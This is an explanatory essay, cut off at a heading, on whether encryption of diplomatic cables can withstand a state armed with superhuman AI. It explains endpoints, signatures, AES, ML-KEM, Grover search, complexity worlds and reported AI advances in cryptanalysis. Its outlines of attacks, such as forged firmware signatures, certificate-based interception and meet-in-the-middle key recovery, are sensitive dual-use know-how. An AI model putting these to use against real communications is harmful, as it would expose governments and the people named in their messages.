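# Whether strong cryptography keeps state communications secure against a superhuman AI adversary

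## How an encrypted state message travels and where it can be attacked

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, that only the holder of the right key can turn back. Governments rely on it for diplomatic reports, military orders and intelligence. The methods now in general use date from the 1970s and later, and their security depends on mathematical problems for which nobody has published a fast solution.

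A state that falls behind its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) may expect to lose ground in industry, weapons and hacking. It may still hope that they cannot read its encrypted messages, because a hard enough mathematical problem would stop an attacker however intelligent it was. That hope depends on the mathematics, but also on a much messier combination of software, machines, keys and clerks. The easiest way to see how these fit together is to follow one message from end to end.

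### Before encryption

Diplomats call their formal messages cables or telegrams. The US State Department's *Outgoing Telegrams* (2007) defines them as record communications between the department, its posts abroad, other agencies and the military. Suppose an embassy sends one to its ministry at home. American practice is a convenient model because the State Department's *Telecommunications Handbook* (2004) describes it publicly. The computer systems in the handbook are long out of date, but someone still has to draft, release, relay and store each cable.

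When an officer types a message, it is not yet encrypted, so a rival with a microphone in the wall or a malicious program on the computer can get all of it without breaking the encryption. The American Foreign Service Association's *From Pouches to Cargo* describes the US embassy in Moscow as a target of surveillance from its opening in the 1930s, with listening devices among the tools. Computers also give off sound and radio energy that can reveal what they process, a problem that American officials study under the name TEMPEST. The State Department calls data "red" before encryption and after decryption, and "black" in between. An endpoint is a device where a message exists in red form, for writing or for reading.

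A second officer then authorises the cable for release, and it gets a signature. In the State Department's usage, this is the typed surname of the Secretary of State or the head of the post, which anyone could type. For a digital signature, the embassy holds a private key, which it never shares, and the ministry holds the matching public key, which it need not hide. A program computes the signature from the text and the private key. The ministry's program can then check the signature against the text and the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even a comma. The rival may well know the public key, but to forge a cable it would have to work out the private key from it or find some other way to produce a signature that passes the check.

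The State Department's handbook names no ciphers, so this imaginary cable uses algorithms approved by the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for American national-security networks. *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists the public algorithms the NSA has approved. For signatures, the NSA prescribes ML-DSA-87, one of a new generation of algorithms meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. In conference slides, Stern (2026) foresaw no major revisions to the list during the move to quantum-resistant methods.

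### The key and the cipher

Symmetric encryption protects the text itself, which means that sender and receiver hold the same secret key. The NSA chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with a key of 256 random bits. The sending machine encrypts the cable with that key, and the ministry's machine decrypts it with its own copy.

For most of history, a courier carried the ministry its copy of the key. Public-key encryption removes the need for one. The ministry's machine generates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The embassy's machine combines a random number with the ministry's public key to produce a secret value and a sealed package. It keeps the secret and sends the package. The ministry's machine opens the package with its private key and obtains the same secret, from which both sides make their AES key. The NSA prescribes ML-KEM-1024 for this exchange.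 A rival tapping the line has the public key, the package and the ciphertext of the cable, but not the private key. Without that key, the rival must solve a problem about lattices (high-dimensional grids of points) that the designers believe is infeasible.

Cryptographers express the difficulty of breaking a cipher as a security level, which is the work required by the best known attack, written as a power of two. At 128 bits, an attacker needs about 2<sup>128</sup> operations, or 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that tried 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and a billion such machines would need about 11,000 years. AES-256 multiplies the number of operations by another 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, a short piece from June 2026, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier notes that each extra bit of key adds almost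 no work for the defender but doubles the attacker's work.

The doubling applies only to an attacker who tries keys one after another, so the phrase "best known" in the definition matters more than the large numbers. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths*, a software vendor's documentation, rates a 3,072-bit key for RSA, the public-key method of 1977, at the same 128-bit security level as a 128-bit AES key. RSA needs the longer key because mathematicians have found attacks on it that are far faster than trial and error. A security level therefore depends on how far cryptanalysis, the search for such attacks, has progressed. Someone better at cryptanalysis can lower it suddenly without more computing power.

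None of this depends on keeping the algorithm secret. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay safe even after the enemy has stolen the system, so that its security depends on the key. Cryptographers have treated this as a first principle ever since. Claude Shannon made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used", in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the 1949 paper that gave the subject its mathematical footing. He called the assumption pessimistic and hence safe, but also realistic in the long run, since a system's owner must expect someone to find it out eventually.

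Shannon also worked out how much ciphertext an enemy needs before only one plaintext fits, which is roughly the size of the key divided by the redundancy of the language. For a simple substitution of letters in English, he got about 30 letters. The same formula, which he derived for an idealised cipher, gives about 110 letters for a 256-bit key. Any ordinary cable is longer than that, so its ciphertext is enough to determine the plaintext, and only the work of extracting it keeps the rival from reading the message.

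### On the line and in the archive

A cable also has a heading. In the State Department's format, it includes codes for the stations on the route, the date and time, serial numbers and a precedence, which runs from ROUTINE up to FLASH for the most urgent matters of foreign relations. This metadata shows who communicates with whom, when, how often and how much. If the heading travels unencrypted, the rival learns that the embassy sent an urgent message at three in the morning, even without reading the message. The department's network encrypts the whole line in bulk, which would hide the headings from a wiretap, but the times and volumes of traffic may still be visible, and an analyst can infer a good deal from those.

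Relay stations are another exposed point. They alter the routing line of the heading as a cable passes through, so their equipment must be able to read at least that line. Where the encryption covers only the link between two stations, the entire cable is in plaintext inside the relay. In 2004 one facility in Beltsville, Maryland, was the primary relay for all of the department's record traffic.

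The rival records whatever messages it cannot read, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Storage is cheap, and a decryption method developed in ten years will still work on the stored messages. According to *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, many people believe that intelligence agencies already do this. A cable that names a source or gives a government's real negotiating position may need protection for decades.

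At the ministry the process runs in reverse. The private key opens the package, the AES key decrypts the text, and the embassy's public key confirms the signature. The cable is now in plaintext, and copies go to its addressees and to an archive, where they may stay for years. An attacker who gets into the archive does not need the intercepted ciphertext. The BuzzFeed News article *Years After Manning Leaks, State Department Cable System Lacks Basic Security* reported that SMART, the department's system for sending and archiving cables, lacked basic technical protections. It drew on internal documents and people who had worked on the project. The report is old, and the department may have fixed the faults since. The possible damage was also limited because SMART does not use the TOP SECRET marking, according to the State Department's *TAGS/Terms Handbook* as it stood in 2012.

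### How a forgery becomes a leak

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the services that cryptography can provide. Confidentiality, which encryption provides, means that outsiders cannot read the message. Authenticity, which the draft divides further, means that the message comes from its stated sender and that nobody has altered it on the way. Signatures help to provide authenticity. An attacker may defeat either service alone.

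A rival that can forge the manufacturer's signature on software updates for the embassy's cipher machine can read cables without breaking the cipher. The machine accepts any update whose signature checks out, so the rival can install a program that copies each cable before it is encrypted. The NSA treats signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, as the more urgent part of its transition because the device's method of checking them often cannot be changed later, so a weak method may stay for the life of the system.

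The rival's other route is to impersonate the ministry. When the embassy fetches the ministry's public key, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to the ministry. With a forged certificate, the rival can substitute its own key. The embassy then agrees on a shared secret with the rival, which decrypts the cable, reads it, encrypts it again under the ministry's real key and passes it on. If the rival can also forge the embassy's signature where the exchange requires one, the attack can go unnoticed at both ends.

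A forgery helps the rival only in exchanges that take place after it learns to make one, because it cannot insert itself into past exchanges. Breaking the key exchange or the cipher also lets the rival read messages it recorded earlier.

Encryption does not protect availability, the assurance that messages get through. A rival can still cut the line or flood the network. Doing so reveals nothing directly, but it may help the rival learn something later, because officials who cannot use the secure system will be tempted to use a less secure one.

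### Classified networks and everything else

Official systems differ in how they are protected. The State Department's *Networks* (2024) describes ClassNet, which carries material up to SECRET, and OpenNet, which carries sensitive but unclassified information. Only hardware the department owns and has approved may connect to ClassNet. The NSA requires commercial encryption equipment to use public algorithms and pass official validation, while "high-grade" equipment follows separate rules. If some high-grade ciphers are secret, their secrecy may slow a rival down, but by Kerckhoffs's principle, security should not depend on it.

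Keys get stricter treatment as well. A central office accounts for the keying material, and the most sensitive steps require two people to be present. Some systems use keys that both ends received in advance instead of public-key exchange. The NSA warns that such pre-shared keys are complicated to manage, but considers them a better stopgap against quantum computers than new public-key algorithms that have not yet passed validation.

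Outside these networks, communications have only the protection that commercial products provide. Officials use ordinary phones and messaging apps. An app such as Signal needs public-key methods because it has to establish keys between people who may never have met. The State Department also keeps plain internet connections outside its own security services. Its rules bar sensitive information from them, except for limited amounts in an emergency when no secure channel is available. A rival will seek a cable's contents wherever they are easiest to get, including a phone call in which two diplomats discuss them.

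### The assumed adversary

The adversary assumed here is a state with AI that exceeds the best human experts in mathematics, hacking and persuasion. It records all traffic on any network it can reach. Its computing power is vast but finite, and the laws of physics limit what it can do. This assumption is harsher than the evidence strictly requires, but it follows Kerckhoffs in spirit, because a defender whose secrets must last thirty years should plan for the capabilities an opponent may have by then.

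The idea of a superhuman AI adversary is already partly close to describing existing AI. In June 2026 Schneier credited AI with a "superhuman ability to find vulnerabilities in software", but added that it was not advancing cryptography. By September AI Frontiers had cited new attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, on two algorithms, although one was a deliberately simplified version of AES.

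Shannon first asked how secure a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and then, separately, how much work an enemy must do to break it. The second question applies to the AI-equipped rival, which cannot try all 2<sup>256</sup> keys. Greater intelligence will not let it try them much faster, but might help it avoid the search through a mathematical shortcut or an attack that bypasses the mathematics.

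The cable stays secret from such a rival if two conditions are met. First, the rival must be unable to find a mathematical attack that would let it recover the key or the text with the resources it has while the contents still matter. Second, nothing may leak at either endpoint or anywhere else the cable or its keys exist in usable form. Past experience suggests that leaks are the more likely failure, since according to the NSA, more security products fail because of implementation or configuration errors than because of weak algorithms.

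## The argument that hard mathematics defeats any intelligence, and its unproven premise

Plenty of people are confident that no rival, however intelligent, will find a mathematical attack that exposes the embassy's cable. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To read ciphertext without the key, an attacker has to solve a hard mathematical problem.
2. Intelligence does not make a problem cheaper to solve if the problem has no shortcut.
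3. Each bit that the defender adds to the key doubles the attacker's work.
4. So a state with a lead in AI cannot use that lead to read the messages.

Keith Adams (2026) gives perhaps the purest version of this argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, is mainly attacking proposals for drastic restraints on AI, and he uses cryptography as an example of a barrier that would hold anyway. He complains that "intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove anything about its limits, whereas hardness does have one. He writes that "the intractability results don't care how smart they are", because computational complexity theory deals with the steps and memory that a problem requires under any possible method.

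*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, by a consultant who prepares companies for quantum computers, argues even more bluntly that machine learning cannot overcome the hardness assumptions behind encryption, however advanced it gets. In an online debate around 2016, a complexity theory student posting as lazygraduatestudent argued more carefully that, on plausible assumptions, two people could keep their messages secret from a superintelligence if their devices ran only a text editor and RSA and were connected by a wire. RSA was a poor choice, because a large quantum computer could break it.

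The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in that debate that an AI could not try every AES key but could attack the endpoints. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen also objects more generally that using complexity theory to argue that AI will be weak requires many doubtful premises. AI Frontiers argues that the mathematical problems underlying public-key encryption may not be hard.

### What it costs to try every key

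The premise about key length is the easiest to check with numbers. At 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about ten trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

Computers will get faster. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year and spending on hardware by about 2.5, which together make 3.75. This figure excludes the gains they count from better AI algorithms, which would not speed up a machine that only tries keys. If the rival's search sped up at that rate for ten years, it would run 550,000 times as fast and still need about 20 million years.

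Against an attacker who can only try keys, growth at this rate offsets just under two bits of key length a year. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 adds 128 bits, enough to counter 67 years of that growth. It takes only about 40 percent more computation, because AES-256 encrypts each block of text in 14 rounds rather than 10.

The search also requires energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. If a machine erased only one bit for each key it tried, a generous assumption, trying 2<sup>128</sup> keys would take about 10<sup>18</sup> joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, roughly the annual electricity use of Spain or Britain. The laws of physics therefore do not rule out a 128-bit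 search, although engineering does for now. A chip that used a billion times Landauer's minimum on each key, about three trillionths of a joule, would need more than a million years of the world's present energy use.

For a 256-bit key, the minimum energy needed to try every possibility at room temperature is about 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules. That is over 10<sup>22</sup> years of the Sun's output, or the energy from converting nearly two billion suns entirely into heat and light. Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, so a machine at 3 degrees above absolute zero would need a hundredth as much. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the minimum altogether, but nobody has built one on a useful scale, and it would still have to try the keys one by one.

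### Why a quantum computer only halves the exponent

A quantum computer can search in fewer steps. It can hold a combination of all *N* possible keys, each with a number called an amplitude. Measuring the machine gives a single key, with a probability equal to the square of that key's amplitude. At the start every amplitude is 1/√*N*, so measuring straight away is no better than guessing.

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm repeats two operations on a quantum computer holding a superposition of all *N* possible keys. The computer first encrypts known plaintext under every key in the superposition and flips the sign of the amplitude wherever the result matches the intercepted ciphertext. It then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which raises the amplitude of the right key by about 2/√*N* and slightly lowers the others. After about 0.79 × √*N* rounds, a measurement will almost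 certainly produce the right key.

With *N* possible keys, an ordinary search gains 1/*N* in probability with each key it tries, so it needs on the order of *N* tries. Grover's algorithm gains 2/√*N* in amplitude with each round, so it needs on the order of √*N* rounds. For a 128-bit key, this means on the order of 2<sup>64</sup> rounds instead of 2<sup>128</sup> tries. In 1997 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani published a proof that every quantum algorithm needs on the order of √*N* rounds if all it can do is test whether keys fit.

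The 2<sup>64</sup> rounds are also hard to divide among machines. Each round of Grover's algorithm builds on the amplitudes left by the round before, so the rounds must run in sequence. If *M* quantum computers divide the *N* possible keys between them, each still needs about √(*N*/*M*) rounds, which cuts the time only by a factor of √*M*. A million quantum computers would therefore finish a thousand times sooner than one, whereas a million ordinary computers running an ordinary key search would finish a million times sooner. Christof Zalka showed in 1999 that no other way of dividing the quantum search does better.

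If each round took a microsecond, a single quantum computer would need about 460,000 years to break AES-128. Even that speed is optimistic, because a round includes at least one complete AES encryption and the machine must correct errors throughout. To finish within a year, the rival would need about 210 billion machines. For AES-256, one machine would take about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> years. The NSA's choice of 256-bit keys therefore provides a large safety margin against Grover's algorithm, whether a human or an AI designs the hardware.

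### The limits do not cover shortcuts

These figures assume an attacker who learns nothing from a wrong key except that it is wrong. A cipher can have many keys and still be weak. One that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys, equivalent to 88 bits. The machine that tries 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would take 13 years to try them all, but a person with a pencil can solve the cipher in perhaps an hour, because the letters that replace common letters also appear often, and a partly correct key gives partly readable text.

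Factoring shows the same thing. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* gives the example of 46,346,213, the product of the primes 6,547 and 7,079. Dividing by each prime in turn takes more than 800 attempts. Pierre de Fermat's seventeenth-century method looks instead for two squares that differ by the number. It starts at 6,808, the first whole number above the square root, and works upwards. At the sixth attempt, 6,813² minus 46,346,213 comes to 70,756, which is 266², so the factors are 6,813 − 266 and 6,813 + 266. The method is this fast only because the two primes lie close together, which the size of their product does not reveal. Programs that make RSA keys avoid such pairs.

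Nobody has proved that any cipher in general use is free of such tricks. The one-time pad needs no hardness assumption, but it is a special case with its own drawbacks. Mathematicians are far from the kind of proof needed. In 2022, Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set a record by showing that a certain function requires about 3.1 logic gates for each bit of its input. For a 256-bit input, that is about 800 gates, whereas a defender would want a guarantee of close to 2<sup>256</sup> operations.

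The premise that intelligence cannot make a problem easier without a shortcut is therefore true, but only because it assumes that no shortcut exists. A brilliant attacker contributes by finding shortcuts that others have missed. The cryptographer Bas Westerbaan made both points in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023), a discussion on NIST's mailing list for post-quantum cryptography. He wrote that cryptographers had misjudged the effort before because they did not know certain tricks, but that future AI will make no difference if a much faster method does not exist.

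Confidence based on failed attacks can also be out of date. According to Quanta Magazine, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) declared the Vigenère cipher "unbreakable" in 1868, after three centuries of failed attempts. The German officer Friedrich Kasiski had published a way to break it five years earlier, in a book that few people noticed.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater seem to accept that computational hardness is unproven. They imagine Alice and Bob exchanging messages, protected at first by computational hardness, while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept them. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt post-quantum algorithms. When AIvan can invent new physics, they fall back on a one-time pad, which does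 not rely on computational hardness.

### What cryptography needs from a hard problem

Most modern cryptography requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A computer can work out *f*(*x*) from *x* in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. When *x* is chosen at random and an attacker sees only *f*(*x*), the chance that any given polynomial-time algorithm finds an input with the same output must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of the length of *x*.

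AES provides a candidate one-way function, which turns a key into the ciphertext of a fixed plaintext that the attacker knows. Computing this function takes a fraction of a microsecond, while reversing it means finding a key that produces the given ciphertext. Cryptographers have shown how to build symmetric encryption and digital signatures from any one-way function, but as Quanta Magazine explains, nobody has proved that one exists.

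Adams concedes as much when he discusses whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. A key is easy to check, so if P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were practical, an attacker could find keys efficiently. Adams notes that everyone serious in the field believes that P ≠ NP, and he treats the missing proof as a tiny gap in the argument.

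Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not prove that cryptography is secure. It would mean that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of the hardest problems in NP, but those instances might be rare. An algorithm that recovered all but one key in a trillion would make encryption worthless, even though the worst case would still be hard. Keys are random, so cryptography needs average-case hardness, which means that a randomly chosen instance must typically be hard.

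A problem can be hard in general even though some large cases of it can be solved. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, is among the hardest in NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers solved it for 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and by May 2004 a computation equivalent to about 85 years on one processor had proved that no shorter route existed. The number of possible routes has nearly 99,000 digits, compared with 78 for the number of AES-256 keys.

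Cryptography needs more than average-case hardness, because whoever sets the problem must also know the answer. Multiplying two random primes meets this requirement, since the person who chose them already knows the factors. All of these definitions describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas a real cipher has one fixed size. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI, since a solver may exploit some regularity in the instance at hand. This claim is too strong for cryptography, where designers choose problems to have as few exploitable regularities as possible. A comment under the same post predicts that some ciphers will withstand a superintelligence.

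### What a security proof proves

Cryptographers describe some schemes as provably secure. They have proved a reduction, which means that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some well-studied problem, using an amount of computation that the proof specifies.

Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has an unusually simple security proof. The recipient chooses two secret primes and publishes their product *N*. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. Suppose someone has a machine that can undo this when *N* is 77. A tester picks 9, squares it to get 81, and gives the machine the remainder, 4. The numbers below 77 that produce this remainder are 2, 9, 68 and 75. The remainder doesn't reveal which one the tester used, so half the time the machine will return 2 or 75. If it returns 2, the tester subtracts it from 9 and gets 7, which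 is a factor of 77. If it returns 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. The same method works when *N* has hundreds of digits, so any machine that can decrypt Rabin's ciphertexts can also be used to factor *N*.

Rabin's scheme is provably at least as hard to break as factoring, and nobody has proved the same for RSA. But the proof doesn't establish how hard factoring is. It is valuable because it replaces uncertainty about the scheme with uncertainty about a problem that more people have studied.

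A reduction can also guarantee less security than the problem it relies on. If a proof has to run the attacker's machine 2<sup>40</sup> times to solve a problem that takes 2<sup>128</sup> operations, it guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2<sup>88</sup> operations. AES has no reduction to an older problem, so proofs about systems that use it generally assume that AES is indistinguishable from random scrambling.

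In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that, for certain lattice problems, an algorithm that solved randomly chosen instances of one problem would also solve the worst instances of a related one. This kind of result is rarer, and it means that typical instances of the first problem cannot be easy if the worst instances of the second are hard. But those worst instances could be easy too.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

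*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, describes five possible worlds that are all consistent with what anyone has proved. AI Frontiers bases its case against public-key encryption on these five worlds.

| World | What is true there | What a defender can use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Only methods that need no hardness assumption |
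| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but random ones are easy | Only methods that need no hardness assumption |
| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Only methods that need no hardness assumption |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Symmetric encryption and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists as well | All of these, plus secret keys agreed between strangers |

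Few specialists believe we are in any of the first three. The usual reason, given in AI Frontiers, is that functions that thoroughly scramble their input are easy to find and very different from one another, so it would be surprising if they were all flawed.

In Minicrypt the embassy could still encrypt its cable with AES, but a courier would have to bring the key. It could still sign the cable and check the signatures on software updates if the signature scheme relied only on one-way functions. ML-KEM and every possible replacement for it would fail. A rival that had recorded old key exchanges could recover the AES keys and read the archive.

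The real world appears to be Cryptomania, since several public-key methods have no published efficient attack on ordinary computers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for one-way functions. Public-key encryption needs a problem that is easy for the holder of the private key and hard for everyone else, and only a few highly structured problems seem to qualify. AI Frontiers suggests that any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper discover it. It quotes Schneier, who could imagine aliens with enough mathematics to break public-key methods but not symmetric ciphers, which he called "so much nonlinear muddle".

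Theory gives some support to the distinction. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that standard proof techniques cannot derive secure key agreement from one-way functions alone. This means that confidence in AES does not carry over to ML-KEM, though it does not show that Minicrypt is real.

The five worlds are also too coarse to settle whether a particular cable is safe. Even in Cryptomania, a government could have picked a public-key algorithm with a fatal flaw. A government in Algorithmica might never notice, because an algorithm that is efficient in theory can be too slow to use. If the best algorithm for finding an *n*-bit key took *n*<sup>100</sup> steps, it would count as efficient, but finding a 256-bit key would take 2<sup>800</sup> steps, far more than trying every key.

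### Why cryptography has held when other problems gave way

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow finds the success of cryptography rather mysterious, because computers now cope well in practice with many problems that once looked hopeless, including Go, protein folding and large travelling salesman problems. He wrote about it in *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (Computational Complexity, 2025), after senior American officials had discussed an attack on the Houthis in a Signal group that mistakenly included a journalist. Commentators worried about the phones and the people, but hardly anyone worried about the encryption. Fortnow calls this convenient combination of solvable problems and secure encryption "Optiland", where "only the problems we want to be hard are hard".

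Fortnow's tentative explanation is that machine learning compresses data by finding its structure and discarding the random part. Ciphertext looks completely random, so the learning algorithm finds no structure to use. He says this is only the beginning of a theory.

The argument from hard mathematics explains fairly well why training a neural network on large amounts of ciphertext fails to break a cipher. It is much less reassuring about an AI that works as a mathematician, because such an AI would study the algorithm itself. The AES specification is short, public and highly structured, and an RSA public key is built from the product of two primes. Selection may also partly explain why current ciphers have held, since people stop using a cipher once it is broken.

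Compression has an exact connection with cryptography. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it. Twenty nines in a row have a short description, while 03729563829603547134 may have none shorter than itself. No program can calculate this complexity for every string, but if the definition admits only programs that finish within a set time, the calculation becomes possible, though perhaps extremely slow. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if this time-bounded complexity is hard to approximate on average, in a precise sense.

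One half of the equivalence is fairly easy to see. A cipher can stretch a 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. The cipher and key together are a short description of those bits, but almost no truly random string of that length has a short description. Anyone who could efficiently estimate the complexity of strings could therefore tell the cipher's output from random noise, which a good cipher is supposed to make infeasible. For the other half, Liu and Pass built a function that runs a random program for a limited time and returns the program's length and output. Reversing the function means finding a program of the same length that prints the same output, which is hard if the complexity is hard to estimate.

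The result does not prove that one-way functions exist, but it reduces the problem to one natural question, which an AI mathematician could attack directly. An efficient method of estimating the complexity would give efficient attacks on every candidate one-way function. A proof that no such method exists would guarantee that some one-way function is secure, but AES could still be weak, and Quanta Magazine describes the function that Liu and Pass built as too complicated for real use.

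### AI results on hardness

AI has already cast doubt on one widely held belief about hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. Under the hypothesis, better algorithms may shrink the exponent by a constant factor, but the time must still grow exponentially in the worst case.

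On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof within hours, and Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies' models found their proofs on 16 October. Both companies used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review but warned against treating their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Genewein and colleagues call the results "candidate refutations", and in early December Eurasia Review still described them as claims.

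NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the proofs do not directly break any encryption, and that any wider effect depends on their details. As an invented example, suppose that an attacker writes the search for an AES-256 key as a 3-SAT problem with 10,000 variables, most of them for intermediate steps of the cipher. An algorithm that took 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would refute the hypothesis and need 2<sup>100</sup> steps to find the key, a serious theoretical break. One that took 2<sup>*n*/log₂ *n*</sup> steps would also refute the hypothesis, but it would need about 2<sup>750</sup> steps, which would make it useless to the attacker.

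The result mainly weakens the case for treating a long-standing belief as nearly proven. Hundreds of papers assumed the hypothesis, though belief in it was never unanimous. The result surprised Paturi, but Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. Deployed ciphers rest on different assumptions, which cryptanalysts have attacked far more directly.

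AI has also produced evidence on the other side. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. If the proofs are right, some easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently with arithmetic. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's version passed three independent machine checks, although there was no public record yet of a full review by human mathematicians. It adds that the result does not imply P ≠ NP, but that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Such a proof would rule out Algorithmica and leave Impagliazzo's other four worlds open.

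## Symmetric ciphers: how much safety margin AI has removed

Confidence in AES rests on a long record of failed attacks rather than on a proof. According to *Black Box Cryptanalysis of AES128* (2026), AES has resisted algebraic, linear and differential attacks in the 25 years since NIST adopted it. The only attacks that seem to have recovered keys used side channels, which leak information through a device's physical behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had improved the best attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. How much that matters for full AES depends on what the missing rounds do.

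### How AES scrambles a block

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, in a grid of four rows and four columns. It begins by combining the grid with 16 bytes of key material using XOR, which adds bits without carrying. Then come the rounds, 10 of them for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. Each round has four steps:

1. Substitution replaces every byte with another from a fixed table of 256 entries, called the S-box.
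2. Shifting rotates the second row by one place, the third by two and the fourth by three.
3. Mixing replaces each byte in a column with a weighted sum of all four bytes in that column.
4. Key addition XORs the grid with 16 new bytes derived from the key.

The last round omits the mixing.

If two plaintexts differ in one byte, mixing in the first round spreads the difference to the four bytes of one column. In the second round, shifting moves those four bytes into four different columns, and mixing then spreads the difference to all 16 bytes.

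Spreading would not secure the cipher without the S-box, because the other three steps are linear. A cipher built from them alone would reduce to a set of linear equations, and an attacker who knew one block of plaintext could decrypt every other block sent under the same key. The S-box is nonlinear, and each round applies it to the output of the previous round, so the formula connecting the ciphertext to the key soon becomes too large to write down or solve.

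### Why cryptanalysts remove rounds

Nobody can break all ten rounds of AES-128, so cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer. They look for the largest number of rounds on which some attack beats trying every key, and the remaining rounds are the cipher's safety margin. For AES-128, such attacks reach seven rounds, which leaves a margin of three. The best known attack on the full cipher still takes about 2<sup>126</sup> operations, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for trying every key.

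Most of this work assumes a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker can get the sender to encrypt any text under the secret key and can see the result. American codebreakers did something similar in 1942. They suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the base there report a water shortage, and the Japanese soon reported in a message that AF was short of water. A rival could do the same to an embassy by handing it a diplomatic note that the embassy is sure to send home word for word.

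The seven-round attack is also a meet-in-the-middle attack. The simplest such attack targets a message encrypted twice with separate 56-bit keys, which have 2<sup>112</sup> possible combinations. An attacker who knows the plaintext can encrypt it under every possible first key and store the results, then decrypt the ciphertext under every possible second key and look for a match. That takes about 2<sup>57</sup> operations and a very large table.

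For AES, the attacker chooses sets of 256 plaintexts that, after one round, differ in only one byte, which takes every possible value. Four rounds later, the values of a single byte across the set form a list of 256 entries. There are 2<sup>2048</sup> conceivable lists, but Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2<sup>200</sup> of them. The attacker computes these possible lists in advance and stores them in a table, then guesses enough key bytes to strip the outer rounds from the real ciphertexts and checks whether the resulting list is in the table. It always is if the guess is correct, and almost never is otherwise.

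Later work made the table much smaller. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2012) brought the data, time and memory needed for the seven-round attack each below 2<sup>100</sup>. The AI improved another version of this attack, which uses more data (2<sup>105</sup> chosen plaintexts), with 2<sup>99</sup> operations and 2<sup>90</sup> blocks of storage.

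### The Möbius Bridge

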